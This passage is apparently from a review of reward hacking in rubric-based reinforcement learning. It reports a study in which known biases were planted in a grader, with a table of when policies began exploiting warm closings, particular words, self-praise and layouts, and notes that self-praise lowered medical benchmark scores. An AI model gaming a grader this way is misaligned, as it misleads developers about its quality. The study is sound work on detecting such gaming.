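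Tests written in advance can find problems that training hasn't yet revealed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on coding tasks, describes an adversarial check of the model's training tasks that found many exploits the developers had never seen during training, though a policy might never have used some of them. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has directly measured how far tests on fixed answers understate what a policy finds in training.

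### Planting biases to see which ones policies find

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approached the question from the other side. They planted known errors in a grader and watched which ones a policy exploited. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked it for a chosen pattern:

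reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not. The researchers recorded the bonus and the rubric score separately, so they could see when the total rose but the rubric score didn't improve.

They tested four patterns: particular words, a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout. For each pattern, they trained one 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and another on instruction-following tasks. They considered exploitation to have begun when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the pattern was common among the highest-scoring answers.

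| Training questions | Rewarded pattern | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | not reported | never |
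| Medical | Three-part layout | not reported | never |

The odds ratio compares how common the pattern was in good and weaker answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. If 10% of the weaker answers contained self-praise, a value of 0.53 would mean about 5.6% of the good ones did.

Policies generally found a pattern sooner if it already occurred in good answers. A good answer with a warm closing earns both a high rubric score and the bonus, so training reinforces the closing along with the answer's quality. If the pattern occurs mostly in weak answers, the bonus has to outweigh their lower rubric scores. Policies also found patterns sooner when the bonus was larger. Doubling it moved the start of exploitation from step 91 to step 70 for particular words on medical questions, and from step 301 to step 262 for layout on instructions.

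Wang and colleagues suggest that policies missed the last two patterns because those patterns were rare in those kinds of answer, which fits Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula. The same model wrote a closing remark in 98.7% of trials when asked directly, so inability doesn't explain why that pattern was missed. The model produced the three-part layout in only 66% of trials, which may be why that trick also spread slowly on instructions after the policy found it. Without frequencies for the two missed patterns, the rarity explanation remains a hypothesis.

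### Why an unexploited error can still be dangerous

These results suggest an easy way to decide which written failures to prioritize. A developer can sample answers from the policy before training and count how often each failure appears, especially in answers that otherwise score well. RLR3's grader did worst on deceptive answers, with a false positive rate of 18.0%, but a policy is unlikely to start out writing elaborate mathematics about a list of book prices. It may well discuss a problem and stop without a clear conclusion, so the 11.5% false positive rate on those answers could matter more in training.

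Such a ranking predicts what a policy will find early, which may not be what does the most harm. Self-praise was the last pattern that policies exploited on either set of questions, and it was also the most damaging. Without a planted bias, training on medical questions raised the policy's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words the score reached 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. If Wang and colleagues had stopped every run at step 400, they would have recorded self-praise as unexploited on both sets of questions. They expect longer training would probably have exposed the two missed biases too, but did not test this.

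Changing the task, like training for longer, can lead a policy to exploit an error it had previously missed. The bonus for a warm closing caused no trouble on instruction-following tasks, so a developer who tried the grader only on those tasks could have concluded that the bias was harmless. When the same model trained on medical questions, it was exploiting the bonus by step 68.
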